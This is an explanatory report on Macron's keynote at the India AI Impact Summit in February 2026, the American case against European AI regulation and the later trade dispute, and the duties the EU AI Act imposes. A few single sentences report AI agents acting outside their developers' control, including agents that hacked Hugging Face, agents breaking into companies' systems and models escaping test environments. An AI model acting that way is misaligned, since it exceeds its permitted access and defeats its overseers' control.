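# Macron's defence of European AI regulation at the India AI Impact Summit, February 2026

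## What Macron said in New Delhi

On 19 February 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron gave a keynote speech at the India AI Impact Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in New Delhi. He used part of it to answer American officials who say Europe regulates AI so heavily that it deters developers. He said Europe was "not blindly focused on regulation" and offered a "safe space" for innovation and investment. He also promised to make child protection a priority of France's G7 presidency and to shape the rules for AI with allies such as India. He argued that no country has to accept the dominance of a few others in AI.

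The rules in dispute are those of the European Union, above all the AI Act of 2024, its general law on AI. The Act is an EU regulation, so it binds people and companies in all 27 member states without national parliaments having to copy it into their own law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes such laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where ministers of the national governments sit, can both amend the draft and must agree on a single text. Negotiators usually settle the differences in private before the final votes. Amending a regulation later follows the same process. Macron can press for a rule through French ministers in the Council, but the Council mostly decides by weighted majority, so other governments can outvote France and he cannot promise a rule on Europe's behalf.

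### The summit

The New Delhi meeting, from 16 to 21 February, was the fourth in a series. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in 2024, and France the third in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, France an action summit and India an impact summit. The agenda changed along with the names, shifting away from the dangers of the most advanced systems and towards investment, adoption and access for poorer countries. *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (Embassy of India in Paris, 2025) lists safe and trusted governance as one of several themes at the Paris summit, alongside diversity, sustainability and access to infrastructure.

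The Paris summit also ended in a split. Britain refused to sign the joint pledge on grounds of national security, according to Euronews (2026), and the United States did not sign either. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). Safety returned as a theme of French diplomacy only after New Delhi. In November 2026 Macron gathered around 50 participants in Paris and online, including heads of government and of leading AI laboratories. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026), he came away with three priorities: independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. His office published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026).

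Euronews expected some 250,000 visitors and around 20 national leaders in New Delhi in February, but neither Donald Trump nor the British prime minister. The heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended, while Bill Gates withdrew at the last minute. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, represented the EU and was there to endorse the closing declaration, according to the Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026).

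Macron was not alone in defending rules at the summit. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who spoke directly before him, said the future of AI must not depend on a few countries or "the whims of a few billionaires", according to *Macron defends EU AI rules and vows crackdown on child ‘digital abuse’*, a Guardian report in the Irish Examiner. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanted to prevent "an AI monopoly" and asked for AI that is safe for children. In *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), from the Indian Prime Minister's Office, he says AI should be given "the open sky" while people keep command of it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of an urgent need for "regulation or safeguards" and proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

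### The keynote from start to finish

The fullest record of the speech is *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026), a machine-generated transcript published by Digital Watch, a website that covers digital policy. The transcript is 2,131 words long, and Macron spoke in English for about seventeen minutes.

Macron began with a street vendor in Mumbai who, ten years ago, could not open a bank account because he had no address or papers, and who now takes payments by phone, instantly and free of charge. *India built what no one else did* (2026), from the news agency IANS, records the same opening. This change came through India's digital public infrastructure, a set of shared, state-backed systems on which banks, shops and app makers build their own services. An identity number replaces the missing papers, and a common payment network links any bank account to any phone. Macron cited a digital identity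 for 1.4 billion people, 20 billion payments a month and 500 million health IDs, figures that also appear in The Statesman's *‘AI for geopolitics’* (2026). Modi has since promoted the payment network abroad, telling a Paris technology fair in June that visitors can now use it at the Eiffel Tower, as Raj reported in *PM Modi pitches India’s inclusive AI vision at Paris* (2026).

Macron then turned to the rivalry between the United States and China. The Americans had announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. China had "launched DeepSeek", a company whose cheap and freely downloadable model startled its American competitors. Both events date from January 2025, a few weeks before the Paris summit. AI had become "a major field of strategic competition", he said, and big tech had got even bigger. But he argued that "hegemony from any quarter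 is not a fatality", using "fatality" in the sense of the French *fatalité*, something inevitable.

A language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions, translate or write code. Developers measure its size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A large language model has tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, sometimes more, and runs in a data centre. A small one has a few billion at most, costs far less to run and can fit on a phone, but handles a narrower range of tasks. Training relies on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips first designed for video games that carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. Training the biggest models takes tens of thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, so only organisations with enough chips, electricity and capital can build them.

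Macron said India had chosen small models for particular tasks and offered its start-ups 38,000 GPUs at low rates, while Europe had invested in large models of its own. His European example was Mistral, a Paris company he said was worth €12 billion. He called India's approach "granular and smart" and Europe's "sovereign and scaled", and said "both chose independence". This contrast leaves out India's own large models. Modi had told the Paris summit that India was building a large language model, as the Embassy of India in Paris reported, and the Indian company Sarvam AI launched one with 105 billion parameters in the week of Macron's keynote. Macron also wanted cooperation with American models, on terms of "mutual respect and independence", and did not ask anyone to give them up.

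Macron said France was delivering the 109 billion in AI investment that it had announced in Paris, with 58 billion "in 2025", though he did not make clear whether companies had spent that money or only committed it. Europe as a whole, he said, had committed €200 billion. He added that France had exported 90 terawatt-hours of low-carbon electricity in a year, which he took to mean it could build data centres faster. It had more than 1,100 AI start-ups and was doubling the number of AI scientists and engineers it trains. Four French companies were each pursuing a different technology for quantum computers. He then praised India for getting AI into use, citing advice for 200 million farmers in their own dialects and travel information for 400 million pilgrims.

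Macron first addressed the critics about halfway through the speech. He said Europeans were proving that one can build a competitive AI industry and still protect citizens' data. "Opposite to what some misinformed friends have been saying", he said, "Europe is not blindly focused on regulation." He argued that people could innovate and invest there, but in a "safe space", and said he was sure that "safe spaces win in the long run".

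The reply is about forty words long, roughly two per cent of the speech. Macron did not say who the friends were. The most likely candidate is Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser, who had attacked the AI Act by name at the same summit the day before. Macron also did not explain why safe places should win. His only support is the figures he gave just before, on money, power stations and engineers. These show that investors have not abandoned a regulated Europe, but not that regulation helped to attract anyone.

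Macron then listed the joint projects: an Indo-French institute for AI in health, a partnership to improve hospital administration in Bangalore, an open hardware device for translation into Indian languages and dialects, and an international challenge with UNESCO for AI models that use fewer resources. He grouped them under the phrase "sovereign AI", which broadly means AI whose models, computing power or data a country controls itself. He also mentioned the Africa Forward Summit that France and Kenya were to hold in Nairobi in May. He said no country was bound to "serve only as a market where foreign companies sell their models" and collect its citizens' data.

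Macron then said that one of France's priorities in the G7 would be "children's protection against AI and digital abuse". The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU also takes part, but India is not a member. The chair rotates each year, and the country holding it sets the agenda and hosts the leaders' summit. The group cannot make law, and its statements commit governments only politically. Because those statements require consensus, a French text on children and AI needs the agreement of the American administration, which Macron had just called misinformed.

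Macron said France was "embarking on a process to ban social networks" for children under 15. French deputies had passed a bill to that effect in January, but the Senate had yet to vote, according to an AFP report carried by the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI. He said Greece and Spain were on the same path and told Modi that India would "join this club". He ended this part of the speech by saying that protecting children is not regulation but "civilization". This framing separates the most popular part of his programme from the dispute over red tape, though a legal ban that platforms must enforce is still regulation in any ordinary sense.

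Near the end, Macron gave his main message, that he was determined to go on shaping "the rules of the game" and wanted allies such as India to take part. He cited shared values, including science, the rule of law and "efficient multilateralism", and asked for "appropriate rules to prevent abuse". He did not describe any rule that France and India might write together. He then spoke briefly about the United Arab Emirates, which is helping to pay for data centres in both India and France, and insisted that this was "not dependency". Returning to the example of the street vendor, he said people had once thought it impossible to bring 1.4 billion Indians into the digital economy, and now some say that nobody can compete in AI without $400 billion. He closed by saying that the future belongs to those who "combine innovation and responsibility".

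In *Week 8*, the newsletter writer Bombourg (2026) describes Macron as a salesman in Paris who wanted a softer AI Act and a changed man in New Delhi. The transcript only partly supports this, because most of the first half of the Delhi speech is still a pitch to investors.

### Which words are his

Macron called Europe a "safe space" for investment, according to the transcript, the Guardian's report and the AFP report in the Deccan Chronicle, *Macron Tells AI Summit He's Determined to Shape Rules With Allies* (2026). Some summaries have "safe haven" instead. The difference matters a little because he used the phrase again a few minutes later, when he asked platforms, governments and regulators to make the internet "a safe space" for children. "Haven" suggests a refuge for people who have fled, whereas "safe space" fits both investors and children, which lets him present protection as one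 of Europe's selling points.

In the transcript, Macron names neither the AI Act nor Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which people had used to make sexualised images of children. The Guardian's reporter added both as background, along with Krishnan's criticism, and AFP added the AI Act. Readers could easily mistake this background for part of the speech, and at least one writer seems to have done so. *Macron calls Europe safe space for AI*, a short news item from Digital Watch, reports that Macron pointed to the AI Act as proof that Europe can regulate and grow, but the transcript on the same website contains no such passage. The transcription software may have missed a name, but the Guardian does not quote him on either the Act or Grok.

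Two other accounts overstate what Macron said. *‘Technology with humanity’* (2026), a Press Trust of India report in ThePrint, describes India and France as jointly building a framework for AI, but in the transcript Macron expresses only a wish to shape rules and "this future" together. Outlook Business' *French President Macron Calls On PM Modi to Ban Social Media* (2026) presents the French plan and the invitation to Modi as a call for a global ban. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Says Social Media Curbs for Youth Will Be G-7 Priority* (2026) words the G7 pledge slightly differently from the transcript but doesn't change its meaning.

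The transcript contains errors. Mistral appears as "MIPAL", the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML as "an SML", and the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS) as "EMS Delhi". A start-up called "Ash" is probably the Paris company H, since the letter sounds like that in French. The passage on Africa turns into a meaningless string of words about racism. The transcript gives the French investment pledge in dollars, while Bombourg gives it as €109 billion, and Macron had announced it in euros. Mistral's "over a million major clients" cannot be right for a company of its size. The sentences on regulation, children and allies are safe to quote because reporters in the hall recorded them independently. Figures that appear only in the transcript need a second source.

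### What he said elsewhere on the visit

Macron was in India from 17 to 19 February, and several remarks that now circulate with his keynote were made on other occasions. In Mumbai on 17 February, he and Modi raised relations to a "Special Global Strategic Partnership" (Indian Prime Minister's Office, *India-France Joint Statement*, 2026). Afterwards, speaking of the international order in general, he said that neither country wanted to "be subjected to any form of hegemony" (DW, 2026).

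On 18 February Macron spoke to students at AIIMS in New Delhi. His best-known line from that day was reported in two versions. Lokmat Times' *India, France share "same objective" on AI innovation* (2026) reports that the two countries do not want to be "totally dependent" on American and Chinese models. Business Today's *We don't want to be dependent on US or Chinese model* (2026) reports that they reject dependence on "a totally US or totally Chinese model". In both versions he left room for some dependence, which Business Today's headline omits. He was also franker than he would be on the summit stage. France and India "might be lagging behind the US and China", he admitted, "but we are in the race." Reuters' *Macron talks sustainable AI and partnership with India* (2026) reports that he told the students "we are ready to put regulations". The next morning, in front of the heads of the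 American companies, he emphasised investment.

Macron's most widely reported remark also dates from 18 February, but it was not part of his keynote, which did not mention free speech. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Says Social Media’s Free Speech Arguments Are ‘Bullshit’* (2026) presented it as a dismissal of the platforms' free-speech defence. The Washington Examiner's *Macron calls free speech ‘pure bulls\*\*\*’ while blasting tech company executives* quotes him more fully, as saying that the defence is worthless "if nobody knows how you are guided" to what you read. He was objecting to the secrecy of the algorithms that choose what users see. When journalists raised the remark the next day, he said that he did believe in free speech, on the basis of respect and transparency, according to IANS's *French President Macron blasts critics, calls for equal, reciprocal free speech* (2026).

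### The claims and pledges

Readers can check most of what Macron claimed or promised in the keynote against laws, accounts and signed texts. The exception is his forecast that safe spaces win "in the long run", which ten months is too short to test.

| Claim or pledge in the keynote | What can test it |
|---|---|
| Europe is "not blindly focused on regulation" | The duties that the AI Act imposes, and what the EU has since changed in them |
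| Europe is a space for innovation and investment | How much of the announced €109 billion and €200 billion has become data centres, computers and companies |
| Europe is a "safe space" | How European authorities dealt with a real case of harm, the images that users made with Grok |
| France will ban social networks for under-15s | Whether the bill became law, and how it fits with EU law |
| Child protection will be a G7 priority | What the G7 adopted in 2026, and whether India joined the "club" |
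| India and France are building AI together | The money, staff and working products behind the joint projects |
| Europe will shape the rules with allies such as India | Whether India wants binding rules of the European kind |
| Hegemony is not inevitable | Who owns the models, chips and data centres on which France and India rely |

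## The American objection to European AI rules

In New Delhi, Macron answered a criticism that JD Vance had made a year earlier, at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) described Vance's speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety.

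Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) reproduces four promises Vance made. The administration would keep American AI the "gold standard" worldwide. It would oppose excessive regulation, which "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". It would keep AI free from ideological bias and would not let anyone turn American systems into tools of "authoritarian censorship". It would make sure AI created jobs. Vance also asked the delegates for a "deregulatory flavor" in their discussions.

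The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, an admiring commentary, describes the speech as a rejection of precautionary regulation in favour of "permissionless innovation". Much of the transatlantic dispute is about which of these two approaches to take. A precautionary law makes developers assess and reduce a product's risks before it goes on sale. Under permissionless innovation, developers can release a product without prior approval, and the authorities step in only if it does harm.

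Sriram Krishnan renewed the attack on 18 February 2026, this time naming the AI Act. He told delegates in New Delhi that he would continue to "rant" against laws that were not "conducive to an entrepreneur who wants to build innovative technology", according to the Guardian report in the Irish Examiner. He had worked at Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter before becoming a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where he led the London office. This account of his career comes from the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile from a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government. Krishnan had left the White House by the time the group published it at the end of August.

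### What the US delegation said in New Delhi

Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, led the American delegation. He spoke on 20 February, the day after Macron, so Macron could not have been replying to him. Kratsios (2026) said "We totally reject global governance of AI" in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that governance had to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He accused international forums, including the UN's dialogue on AI governance, of spreading fear. He also warned governments against rules that trade their capacity to build for "the self-satisfaction of technocrats". He did not name the EU, but most listeners would have understood that he meant it.

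In the speech, Kratsios was less hostile to regulation than his best-known line suggests. He named lack of public trust as one of two main obstacles to AI use in America, and said that "regulatory and non-regulatory" policy frameworks were necessary to earn that trust. The administration wanted a national framework that would protect children, prevent censorship, respect intellectual property and safeguard workers. For everything else, he preferred to update existing rules sector by sector, so that a medical regulator, for example, would deal with medical AI.

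He was also promoting American AI exports. More than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States, he said, and every country that writes its own rules sets conditions on that market. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists what the delegation offered instead of common rules. The Commerce Department would include partner countries' own AI companies in American technology export packages, the Treasury would start a fund at the World Bank to help countries pay for AI, and the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers.

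Although the United States rejected global AI governance, Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) notes that it endorsed the summit's closing declaration after staying out of the Paris statement a year earlier. The declaration is voluntary, which made it easier to accept.

### The arguments behind the objection

American officials usually present their complaint as a single case against overregulation. It contains at least five arguments, and some of them conflict.

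Of the American arguments, the one about compliance costs applies most directly to Krishnan's entrepreneur. Much of the work a regulation requires, such as legal advice, documentation and testing, costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. If it came to €200,000 for one product, a start-up with sales of €1 million would spend a fifth of its revenue, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, would spend less than a millionth of its $403 billion. In Paris, Vance used the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as his example. He said that small firms face endless legal bills or the risk of huge fines, and that some simply block European users. Kratsios concluded that a focus on speculative risks "entrenches incumbents". If he is right, European rules strengthen the companies whose dominance Macron was complaining about. The European investment figures can help to answer the separate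 question of how much the rules have deterred investors.

Another argument is that the EU is regulating AI too early. Legislators who regulate a young technology have to guess what it will become, and a bad guess is hard to correct once it is in an EU regulation. *As EU cracks down on AI* (Jones, 2025) reports that Paddy Srinivasan, chief executive of the American cloud company DigitalOcean, said in Paris in July 2025 that companies still needed three to five years to innovate. The EU has since conceded part of the point by postponing some of the AI Act's duties. But waiting is also risky, because AI agents were already breaking into other companies' systems in 2026, and the period Srinivasan described would end between 2028 and 2030.

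American officials also say that European rules single out American companies. This complaint is mostly about the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that puts special duties on "gatekeepers", the platforms that other businesses must use to reach customers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) names six gatekeepers, five of them American: Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The Commission replies that it regulates size and market power, whatever a company's nationality. The list is consistent with both claims because the largest platforms in Europe are mostly American.

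The complaint that European rules single out American companies is hard to reconcile with the complaint that they burden small firms. The obvious way to spare start-ups is to put the heaviest duties on the biggest companies, which are mostly American. A critic can consistently make both complaints only by wanting fewer rules for everyone, which seems to have been Vance's position.

On free speech, Vance criticised the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to act against illegal content and the largest ones to reduce wider risks to the public. He called content moderation "authoritarian censorship", according to Deseret News (2025). In the same speech, he objected to governments keeping adults from reading opinions that officials regard as misinformation. But he accepted that governments should stop predators from reaching children online, which put him closer to Macron on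 child safety than either of them usually sounds.

The last argument is about China. The American Bazaar quotes Vance as saying in Paris that authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He also warned other countries against working with "hostile foreign adversaries" (Stancy, 2025, *'Deregulatory flavor'*). The strongest form of the argument is that rules that slow developers in democracies do not slow Chinese laboratories at home, so every delay helps China catch up. This is a better argument against limits on research than against rules for products sold in Europe, because Chinese companies selling there must follow the same AI Act as American ones.

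### What Macron's reply covered

Macron used his figures to answer only the general charge that Europe cares about little besides rules. He did not say what the AI Act costs a company with ten employees. The closest he came was to give the number of French AI start-ups. That number shows that founders still set up companies in France, but it does not measure what they pay to comply or how many chose another country. He also did not explain why Europe was right to legislate early.

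Macron also said nothing about discrimination against American companies, and an American trade official could quote his passages on European independence as evidence that European digital policy has a commercial purpose. He did not discuss free speech in the keynote.

Macron came closest to answering the American objection when he addressed China. Vance had asked allies to side with the United States in a race against China, and Macron refused to choose, rejecting hegemony by either country. An official who believes that who will be safe depends on the outcome of the race would find this evasive, but it is a reasonable position for a government that buys its chips from one of the two countries and is wary of both.

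Macron's promise to protect children was also well chosen. Vance and Kratsios had both listed child protection among the legitimate purposes of government, so Washington would find it the hardest part of the European programme to attack.

### Tariffs, trade probes and visas

The United States had already moved from speeches to threats of trade penalties. Its main instrument is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president impose tariffs and other penalties on countries whose trade practices the government finds unreasonable or discriminatory. President Trump threatened to use it against the EU on 5 September 2025, after European regulators fined Google $3.5 billion over its advertising business, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. On 16 December, the US Trade Representative, the office that conducts American trade policy, went further and named European companies that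 could face retaliation. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists the software company SAP and Mistral, which Macron used as an example in New Delhi two months later.

A week after that threat, on 23 December 2025, the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. One was Thierry Breton, the French former commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act. The others worked for organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

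In April 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that his government was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the Commission "really for the first time ever". *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that defends the technology industry, quotes him and explains how an investigation might work if the talks failed.

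On 26 June Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on imports from EU countries that were planning new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. Such taxes usually apply to the revenue of large online companies, so American companies would pay most of the tax. In July a group of US lawmakers asked Trump to open a Section 301 trade investigation of both the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, according to Stanciuc's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (21 July 2026).

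Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for using its search engine and app store to steer consumers towards its own services. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), Greer complained that the EU's fines on Google now totalled more than 2 per cent of the EU's budget. Dialogue, he said, "can only take place during a ceasefire". On 24 July Trump announced an investigation in a social media post that accused Europe of "robbing" American companies. The Trade Representative has to open such a case formally, and it is unclear whether Greer did so. The threat was still serious, because Trump had just used Section 301 to impose new tariffs on more than 60 countries after the Supreme Court struck down his biggest ones.

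In October the administration warned again that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless Brussels softened enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026). By late November some European leaders were open to a fight with Trump over a digital tax, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), which also relies on Politico. The article also reports Macron's reminder that France had backed such a tax since 2018.

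The stated reasons for these measures were competition fines, digital taxes and content moderation, not the AI Act. Krishnan's rant and the trade war are part of the same dispute over European digital law, but Washington has used economic pressure mostly on behalf of companies that already earn billions in Europe, and hardly at all for the entrepreneur Krishnan spoke of.

### The American position by December 2026

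American politics changed a good deal in the months after the New Delhi summit, partly because of a series of safety incidents. In one, OpenAI agents acting outside the company's control hacked Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

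*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission was asking the same two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. American and European officials were investigating the same laboratories over similar events, nine months after a White House adviser had mocked Europe for regulating them. But the FTC is relying on its long-standing authority over unfair and deceptive practices, which it applies after something has gone wrong, whereas the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks beforehand. An American official can therefore support the FTC's inquiry and still reject the European law.

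Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, according to surveys that Uuk cites from the Financial Times. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), the AI policy publication Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but noted that it would still need Trump's signature. The result prompted Brussels to renew its push for global rules, though it had so far failed to persuade Trump.

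In August, Scott (2026) wrote in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* that the EU and US were gradually moving closer on AI governance and children's safety while their relations got worse. He traced the loss of trust mainly to Trump's attempt to annex Greenland, which had nothing to do with technology. If he is right, a softer AI Act would not have earned Europe much goodwill in Washington.

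In early December the executive branch still held the view Kratsios set out in February, that each country should govern AI for itself. It also had not withdrawn its demands over the Digital Markets Act. The new Congress does not sit until January 2027.

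## The AI Act: the law under attack

In New Delhi, Macron defended the European rules without describing them. The AI Act mostly regulates how people use AI. A company that puts a language model into a spam filter has almost no duties under the Act, but it has many if it puts the same model into a program that picks job candidates. A separate chapter covers the companies that build the models. Whether this amounts to "blind" regulation depends on how well the Act matches duties to risks, and on whether anyone enforces them.

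### How the Act sorts AI systems

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, sets out four levels of risk. The EU bans practices at the highest level. Companies may not, for example, build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photos from the internet, or use AI to infer the emotions of employees or pupils without a medical or safety reason. Nobody may give people a social score that leads to unjustified treatment. Eight such bans have applied since February 2025. The 2026 amendment added a ban on systems that produce nudified images or child sexual abuse material, which applies from December 2026.

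Some bans have exceptions. Police may not scan a crowd with live facial recognition, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate a suspect in a serious crime. They need approval from a court or an independent authority, but in an emergency they can start scanning first and request it within 24 hours. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the Act's exact wording and marks every change made in July.

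High-risk systems are legal, but only under strict duties. Some are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a surgical robot, that must already be inspected by an outside body under EU law. Others are high-risk because of their purpose. The Act's *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists these sensitive purposes in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections.

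A system with a listed purpose can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, this can apply to software that performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. A program that files CVs by language would probably qualify. But the exemption never applies to profiling, which means evaluating people automatically from their personal data. A developer who relies on the exemption must write down the reasons and register the system, so that the authorities can check.

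For systems below the high-risk class, the Act mainly requires transparency. Chatbots must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. *Deciphering the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists chatbots, generative AI and deepfake tools among the systems covered by these rules, most of which started to apply on 2 August 2026. A system can fall under several sets of rules at once. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants must identify itself as a machine and also meet the high-risk requirements.

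Everything else, such as spam filters and most video games, counts as minimal risk. The only general duty concerns "AI literacy", the knowledge that staff need to use AI sensibly. Companies originally had to ensure a sufficient level of it, but since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support it.

### Whom the Act reaches

An American company that sells AI in the EU has the same duties as a French one. The Act applies to "providers", which develop a system or model and market it under their own name, wherever they are based. It also applies to "deployers", the organisations that use a system in their work. Even if the provider and deployer are both outside the EU, the Act covers them if people in the EU use the system's output. A recruitment agency in New York that uses AI to rank candidates for an employer in Lyon is therefore covered, even if its software is in America.

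Foreign providers of high-risk systems must appoint a representative inside the EU, whom the authorities can ask for documents. This adds a cost that European competitors do not have.

The Act does not cover military or national security systems, or people who use AI privately. It also exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, banned or require a transparency notice. Research and testing before a product goes on the market are exempt too, which drew little attention until models started to escape from their test environments.

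### An example: ranking job applicants in France

Take an American firm with a yearly turnover of €2 billion that sells French employers a tool for ranking job applicants. The Commission's overview names CV-sorting software as a high-risk use. Because the tool evaluates people from their personal data, it counts as profiling and cannot use the exemption. The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for such tools to 2 December 2027. From then on, the firm will have to take these steps before it sells one:

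1. Identify the risks to applicants, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them. One obvious risk is that the tool will mark down women who took time off to raise children. The firm has to test for such problems against measures that it chose in advance.
2. Check the data. It must be relevant and representative of the place where employers will use the tool, so a system that learned only from American CVs could fail because it misjudges French diplomas. The firm must look for bias and correct it. It may use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, but only if no other data will do.
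3. Build in records and human control. The tool must log events automatically, and a recruiter must be able to understand a ranking, overrule it and stop the system. It also has to be accurate and resist attacks.
4. Write technical documentation for the authorities and instructions for employers, with the tool's accuracy and known risks.
5. Set up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data and incident reports, with named managers responsible.
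6. Assess whether the tool meets all these requirements. The firm does this itself, because the Act does not require an outside inspector for recruitment tools.
7. Sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE marking that also appears on toys and electrical goods, enter the tool in an EU database and appoint a representative in the EU.

After the sale, the firm must monitor how the tool performs. It has to keep the documentation for ten years and any logs under its control for at least six months. If the tool breaks the rules, the firm must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so the firm may have to report unlawful discrimination to the authorities, as it would a physical injury.

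The French employer has duties as well. It must follow the instructions, put a trained person with real authority in charge of oversight, and tell its staff representatives and the applicants that it uses the tool. A public employer must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the tool. Uuk reported that the Commission was still collecting comments on a template for that assessment in November 2026. Rejected applicants can complain to the national authority, and the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces both provisions.

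*Article 99* of the Act sets the maximum fine for breaches of a provider's duties at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €2 billion, the firm could be fined up to €60 million, even if France accounts for a tiny share of its sales.

If the tool also read applicants' emotions from video interviews, the firm would be breaking a ban that has applied since 2025. The maximum fine for banned practices is €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, which for this firm is €140 million. For a small or medium-sized company, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, according to the copy of the Act published by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. A start-up with sales of €1 million that neglected the duties in the list would therefore risk a fine of at most €30,000.

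### The duties of a company that supplies a model

If the American firm built its tool on another company's language model, that company would not have to examine French job rankings for bias. Its duties concern the model itself, regardless of how customers use it.

Chapter 5 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires suppliers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Suppliers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training material. Those that release a model under an open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duties. The maker of the ranking tool needs the information about the underlying model to assess its own product properly.

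The Act has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", meaning those advanced enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Their suppliers must also notify the Commission when they develop one, evaluate it (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and intrusion.

The law identifies these models first by the amount of computation used to train them. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, it presumes systemic risk above 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The Commission's *General FAQ* uses a figure one hundred times lower, 10^23, as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all.

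Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb: six times the number of parameters, times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the higher threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 100 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 10^25

Training a model that reaches the threshold would take about a month on 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second. The European Commission puts the cost at tens of millions of euros and says only a handful of companies make such models. Few start-ups could cross the threshold by accident.

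A supplier can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if its abilities or impact are comparable, including after a warning from its independent scientific panel.

| | Tool that ranks applicants | General-purpose model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the duties apply | Its purpose is on the Annex III list | It can do many different tasks | Training above 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision |
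| Main duties | Risk management, data checks, human oversight, self-assessment | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training material | The general-purpose duties plus evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| Who enforces them | National authorities | European Commission | European Commission |
| Enforcement starts | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Maximum fine on a turnover of €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | €60 million |

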